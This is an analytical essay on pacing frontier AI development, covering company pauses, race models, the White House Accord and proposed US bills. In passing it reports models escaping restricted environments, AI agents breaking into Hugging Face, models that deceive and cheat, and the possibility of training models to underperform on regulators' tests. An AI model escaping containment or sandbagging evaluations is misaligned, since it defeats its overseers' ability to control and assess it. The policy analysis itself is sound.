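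刘 quotes some online commenters who suspected that the pause was marketing, or that companies might blame safety when a training run goes badly. Outsiders would need data from inside OpenAI to rule out these explanations. The pause may also have done little harm to OpenAI's business. Altman still expected to release new models soon, with the delay affecting later ones, and OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter.

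OpenAI paused training again in September after another model escaped from a restricted environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The company is evidently willing to stop after an accident, but the improvements it made in August did not prevent the September escape.

### Anthropic's delay and release pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive said the company slowed down in November without an incident to prompt it (Amodei, 2026). He announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

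Anthropic's six-week training delay slows AI progress by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, so its researchers can use the six weeks to find improvements for the training run. The delay could still be more valuable than this estimate suggests if Anthropic uses it to finish security work before the more powerful model exists.

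The 14-day wait is also a small sacrifice. If Anthropic had a new model every 90 days, its researchers could rely on the previous model for the first 14 days and use the new one for the remaining 76.

The release pause could cost more, because it has no fixed end date and customers may switch to a rival with a newer model. The pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It should reduce misuse by customers, but it doesn't address accidents with models Anthropic uses internally.

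Amodei presents the measures as first steps towards a law that would apply to every frontier company, and argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top" by attracting staff and customers, which gives its rivals a reason to copy it. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This would be competition on safety, but the evidence comes from someone with an interest in the answer. Better evidence is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's in 2023, though copying a policy costs a company much less than copying a delay.

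Critics have suspected financial motives behind Anthropic's warnings. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the company had reportedly filed for its share sale days before it called for an industry-wide slowdown in June 2026, which led observers to link the two. A financial motive explains the November measures less well, because investors had already bought the shares. The money from the sale may instead have made it easier for Anthropic to be cautious. Lobbying is another possible motive, since a company that already follows the rules it proposes would have less to change if they became law.

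Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is hard to check because nobody can observe what the company would have earned otherwise. A month before the delay, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credited the company with some costly choices but called its safety culture "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)". The November measures fit both parts of that judgement. No law required them, and the release pause could become expensive, but the only available estimate of the training delay's effect is a few days.

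Anthropic hopes to formalise the measures over time. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current, so the company could end the measures without breaking a commitment in that document. The measures were two days old at that point, so no rival had had time to take advantage of them.

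## What can hold a safety margin in place

AI companies have paused training and delayed models without a law requiring it, though mostly for a few weeks at a time. A larger safety margin has to last even when a rival could gain by ignoring it. Rivals can sometimes maintain one on their own, if each expects the other to respond to a violation. Otherwise a government has to change what they gain by hurrying.

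### When rivals restrain themselves

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two competing AI firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, safety research advances steadily, and there is no danger as long as neither firm's capability is ahead of it. Once either firm gets ahead, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

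Suppose developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety research advances half as fast as the firms can. Each firm's profit then grows by about 10% a year if both race, and by 5% if both slow to the pace of safety research. Slowing down together lowers each firm's growth by 5 points, so it benefits them only if racing would bring a yearly risk of disaster above 5%.

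A firm that slows down alone loses more. It gives up half of its own 20%, and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before, so it loses 10 points. In general, if the risk is the same however far ahead of safety research the firms are, the two thresholds are

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-g)\,\alpha$$

where $g$ is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, $\alpha$ is the growth in profit from a firm's own development, and $\beta$ is the loss from its rival's.

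When the risk is below 5%, the firms race. Between 5% and 10%, they may either race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Both would prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races again earns 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. Above 10%, an all-out race can't last, because a firm with a small lead does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does.

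This means some safety improvements can increase risk. If a better emergency shutdown system cut the yearly risk from running ahead of safety research from 12% to 4%, two firms that had kept to the safe pace would start to race, and their yearly risk would rise from zero to 4%. Faster safety research has the opposite effect. If it advanced at three-quarters of the firms' top speed instead of half, the thresholds would fall to 2.5% and 5%, because firms would give up less growth to keep pace with it.

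In the middle range, the firms can keep to the safe pace by threatening to race if either one breaks away. The threat works only if they can see each other's progress, because a firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead before its rival can react, and keeps it. In the example, if the firms discount future profits by 15% a year and the risk is 6%, restraint can last only if each sees the other's progress within about two years. If everything moved ten times as fast, the limit would be about eleven weeks. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as METR's, could shorten the delay in seeing a rival's progress.

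The firms in this model know how large the risk is, but real companies disagree about it, and a company that believes the risk is 2% a year will race even if the true figure is 12%. The result also depends on the disaster hurting the firms themselves, so it is no reason to expect restraint when the harm would fall mostly on outsiders.

### What one company can achieve alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports less encouraging results. Three racing companies each put 50% of their compute into capability research and reach AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them as a group, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

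The gap comes from what each company gains by being early. With $N$ companies, one of them will accept another month's delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by at least

$$N\rho + \kappa\,(N-1)\,\pi$$

Here $\rho$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the market, and $\pi$ is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With Gan's numbers, a company would accept a delay only if it reduced the danger by about 8.3% a month. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to rivals, and 7.5 from the contest for the market. A rule that binds every company delays them all equally, so it doesn't change who wins, and the companies as a group would accept any delay that reduced the danger by more than 0.25% a month.

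These figures illustrate how a contest could matter and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, and Gan set the strength of the contest at whatever value would make companies choose the assumed racing speed, so the contest was bound to account for most of the hurry. If the contest were half as strong, the race would take 29 months and carry a 49% risk; if it were twice as strong, the race would take under 15 months and carry an 81% risk. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would lower the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

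The benefit of delay also depends on safety research making progress in the meantime. Without that progress, even companies acting together would not slow down.

If one of the three companies adopts the common rule's pace but the other two don't have to, those two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as a rule for all three would achieve. A voluntary agreement among all three would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

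The two models disagree about voluntary restraint mainly because the companies in Gan's model choose a speed once and can't punish a rival that abandons restraint. AI companies can respond to one another, which makes the more hopeful model a better fit. But they keep much of their research secret, and there are more than two of them, so the threat of a response is weaker than between two firms that can clearly see what the other is doing.

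### The race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top" relies on competition, since rivals copy a careful company to avoid losing staff, customers or public approval. The careful company also publishes its safety methods so that others can use them, and its risk analyses so that the public can judge the whole industry. Amodei says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

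This mechanism is plausible for staff. Companies offer enormous sums to a small number of top researchers, so a practice that attracts a few of them is worth money. But researchers also want to work on the best models, and a company that falls behind because of its caution may lose them.

Amodei accepts a version of this problem. The race to the top works better for the leading company because it has more influence over the others, but a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The strategy is therefore hard to test, since almost anything Anthropic does to keep its lead can count as part of its safety plan, and a sceptic could call the same actions ordinary competition.

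The best recent example of a safety measure spreading among rivals is outside evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as its employees. Later that month, Anthropic and five other companies signed an agreement with the White House that includes independent audits. Anthropic may have helped to set the standard, but accidents with AI agents that summer had already given the government and the other companies their own reasons to want audits. There is no comparable example of a rival copying a long delay.

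Critics doubt that Anthropic uses its position as it said it would. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the company has long defended being at the frontier partly by saying that this gives it influence in Washington. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim calls the draft much weaker than a bill already in Congress, and argues that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

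Anthropic said it would revise its leaked draft of an AI safety bill after a backlash (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published principles for a law that would limit the speed of AI development. If the backlash contributed to this, public pressure improved the company's position, but the pressure came from critics rather than a competitor.

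### What each remedy changes

The condition for Smith and Jones, the two workers who both took the risky job, also shows how different remedies work. Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to spend three more months testing a model. Skipping the tests saves a company 20, but running them prevents losses of 50. A company gains 60 by getting ahead of the other and loses 60 by falling behind.

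If its rival runs the tests, a company then gets 20 + 60 = 80 by skipping them and 50 by running them. If the rival skips them, the company gets 20 by skipping them and 50 − 60 = −10 by running them. Both companies therefore skip the tests and get 20 each, instead of the 50 each they would get if both tested. The table shows some ways to change this.

| What changes | Example | Savings plus gain from getting ahead | Value of testing | Result |
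|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 80 | 50 | Both skip |
| The prize | The winner must share its profits, so getting ahead is worth 25 | 45 | 50 | Both test |
| The cost of speed | A company that releases early pays a fee of 35 | 45 | 50 | Both test |
| The number of rivals | There is only one company | 20 | 50 | It tests |
| Liability | The company must pay for harm to outsiders, so testing is worth 90 | 80 | 90 | Both test |
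| A floor on safety | The law requires the tests | Not available | 50 | Both test |

A remedy that is too weak may achieve nothing. With a fee of 20 instead of 35, skipping the tests would still bring 60, so both companies would skip them and pay the fee. A floor avoids this problem if inspectors can enforce it.

The right remedy also depends on who would suffer from an accident. If outsiders bore most of the harm, the tests might be worth only 10 to the company. It would then skip them even without a rival, so a smaller prize or fewer competitors would not help, though a fee, a floor or liability still could.

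Liability has its own limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. Amodei worries that a group of AI agents as badly behaved as the ones that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had less than $150 billion to draw on at the end of September. A company's owners lose nothing more once it is bankrupt, so liability works better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. Courts also act only after the harm, and must establish which company's model caused it.

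Requiring a minimum level of safety spending doesn't remove the reward for speed. When companies in Gan's model must spend 25% of their compute on safety, they raise their research share from 50% to 75% by taking compute from customers. They respond similarly when safety research becomes 25% more productive. The risk would fall from 75% to 63% at their original speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

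Visibility isn't in the table because it works over time. If two companies can see each other's progress, each can offer to test for as long as the other does. Evaluators inside each company would have to tell its rivals, or a regulator those rivals trust, whether the company was keeping to the agreed pace, but they wouldn't need to reveal how its models work.

Companies could also publish all their capability research at once. In Gan's model, this slows them to the same pace as a common rule on speed would, because no company can get ahead and each one's research adds to a danger that all share equally. Real companies would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign competitors would read the rest. Criminals could also use published AI systems, a risk Gan's model leaves out. Full openness therefore looks like a poor substitute for a rule on speed.

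### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and of the chip company Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Gan, each company is to have:

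- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- oversight of the results by an independent committee of its board

The signatories also plan regular meetings to agree on safety standards. The Accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results or limit how fast they develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

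The Accord is unlikely to slow a race, since it doesn't change what companies gain by winning or lose by moving fast. It could still make each model safer, if the audits find problems and the companies fix them. It might also help companies restrain themselves later, because having an outside auditor who knows what a company's unreleased models can do is a first step towards letting rivals check on one another. But the auditor's report is confidential and goes to the company's own board, so rivals don't see it.

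The Accord has become somewhat firmer since September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The companies also acknowledge in their text that it may make sense to turn the four measures into law. Such a law would make it harder for a company to drop its audits when a rival pulled ahead, but each company could still choose its speed.

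### Proposals for a common pace

Amodei has called for progressively stronger constraints on AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and for the government to block dangerous models. In September he proposed three steps for pacing the whole industry. First, every frontier company would accept embedded evaluators, like the supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank staff. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

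Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack other computers, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. Delay is valuable in Gan's model because of the same assumption, but nobody has measured how much safety research an extra year would produce.

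*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support for pacing. Their support is consistent with a race in which each would prefer that everyone slowed down. But expressing support is easy before there is a rule, and they may disagree once someone drafts one. In November Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

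By early December, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in how much they would do about competition.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
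|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sponsors** | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who tests models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| **Floor on safety** | No binding federal standards | Approval needed before release | Government safety standards |
| **Direct limits on speed** | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

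The MONITOR Act would slow a company that was not ready for approval and stop it from gaining customers by releasing a model too early. But a company could still race to build a more powerful model for its own use. The SAFE AI Act would cover more of this gap because its tests would apply before internal use as well as before release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

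Its main novelty is that the regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve, or what goes into developing them. The regulator could also require a given level of human oversight, which could in effect ban AI research done without people. A limit that applied to every American company would come closest to the common rule in Gan's model. It could also let companies keep some of what AI saves them, because a company that can't get ahead by moving faster has more time for tests.

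*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' press release, emphasises that the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties. Maloy is the only Republican supporter so far, and the bill is still a discussion draft. Other proposals have not moved either. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that senators saw no prospect of progress on an AI kill switch bill, a ban on superintelligence or a further safety bill.

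Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. The whole race in Gan's model lasts 18 months. At the rate METR reported in November, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would grow 32-fold in that time. A fixed deadline might even encourage companies to rush to finish their most ambitious training runs before the limits applied.

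### What a common rule would cost

Antitrust law is an obstacle to companies that want to slow down together. It exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to offer customers less, and an agreement to delay better models could do that. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would therefore need government support. According to Gan, qualifying research ventures and joint standards are judged case by case under American guidance instead of being banned outright, but even the Accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. A law that set the pace would remove most of this difficulty, because the companies would not have to agree on one among themselves.

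A law could still protect the largest companies. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that intervention would mainly preserve the profits of established firms. If approval cost $100 million, a company with $40 billion in revenue could easily pay it, but a start-up might give up. Limits on growth could also lock in the current ranking, since a trailing company can catch up only by improving faster than the leader. Regulators could reduce both problems by applying the rules only to the most capable models and letting trailing companies improve faster. In some race models, fewer competitors also mean less danger, but customers would then lose some of the price cuts they have gained from competition.

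Foreign companies are harder to regulate because American law doesn't bind developers in China. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly for this reason. He wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking a safety agreement with China, and he welcomes a hotline that the two countries have set up for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. Until they agree on such a limit, the size of the American lead roughly determines how long a domestic rule can slow American developers before foreign rivals catch up. That time also depends on whether Chinese developers are racing toward the same goal and how much they rely on copying American models, because slower American progress would also slow developers who rely on copying.

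Delay also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Gan's common rule is the one that suits the companies, so it leaves out the patients who would wait an extra 51 months for better AI and the people outside the companies who would suffer in a catastrophe. Limiting the delay would keep much of the safety benefit. If companies could slow down by at most 12 months, the risk in the model would fall from 75% to 47%. The first year of delay lowers the risk by more than 2 percentage points a month, compared with about 1 point a month for the remaining 39 months.

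Companies would also look for ways to compete that the rule left open, as navies did with cruisers after the Washington treaty and cigarette companies did with print. A limit on computing power would raise the value of better algorithms, which let a company get more from the same chips. A limit on releases would encourage companies to keep their best models for internal use, where rivals find them harder to see. A limit on measured ability would cover more of these routes, but a company could train its models to do worse on the regulator's tests or delay testing them.

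The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator limit either what AI models can do or the inputs used to build them, and the regulator would probably need to do both. Limits on inputs are easier to verify, since inspectors can count chips much as they once measured battleships. In share trading, batch auctions avoid this kind of race by removing most of the reward for being fastest. No proposal before Congress does the same for AI, so the first company to build a much better model would still win a very large market.
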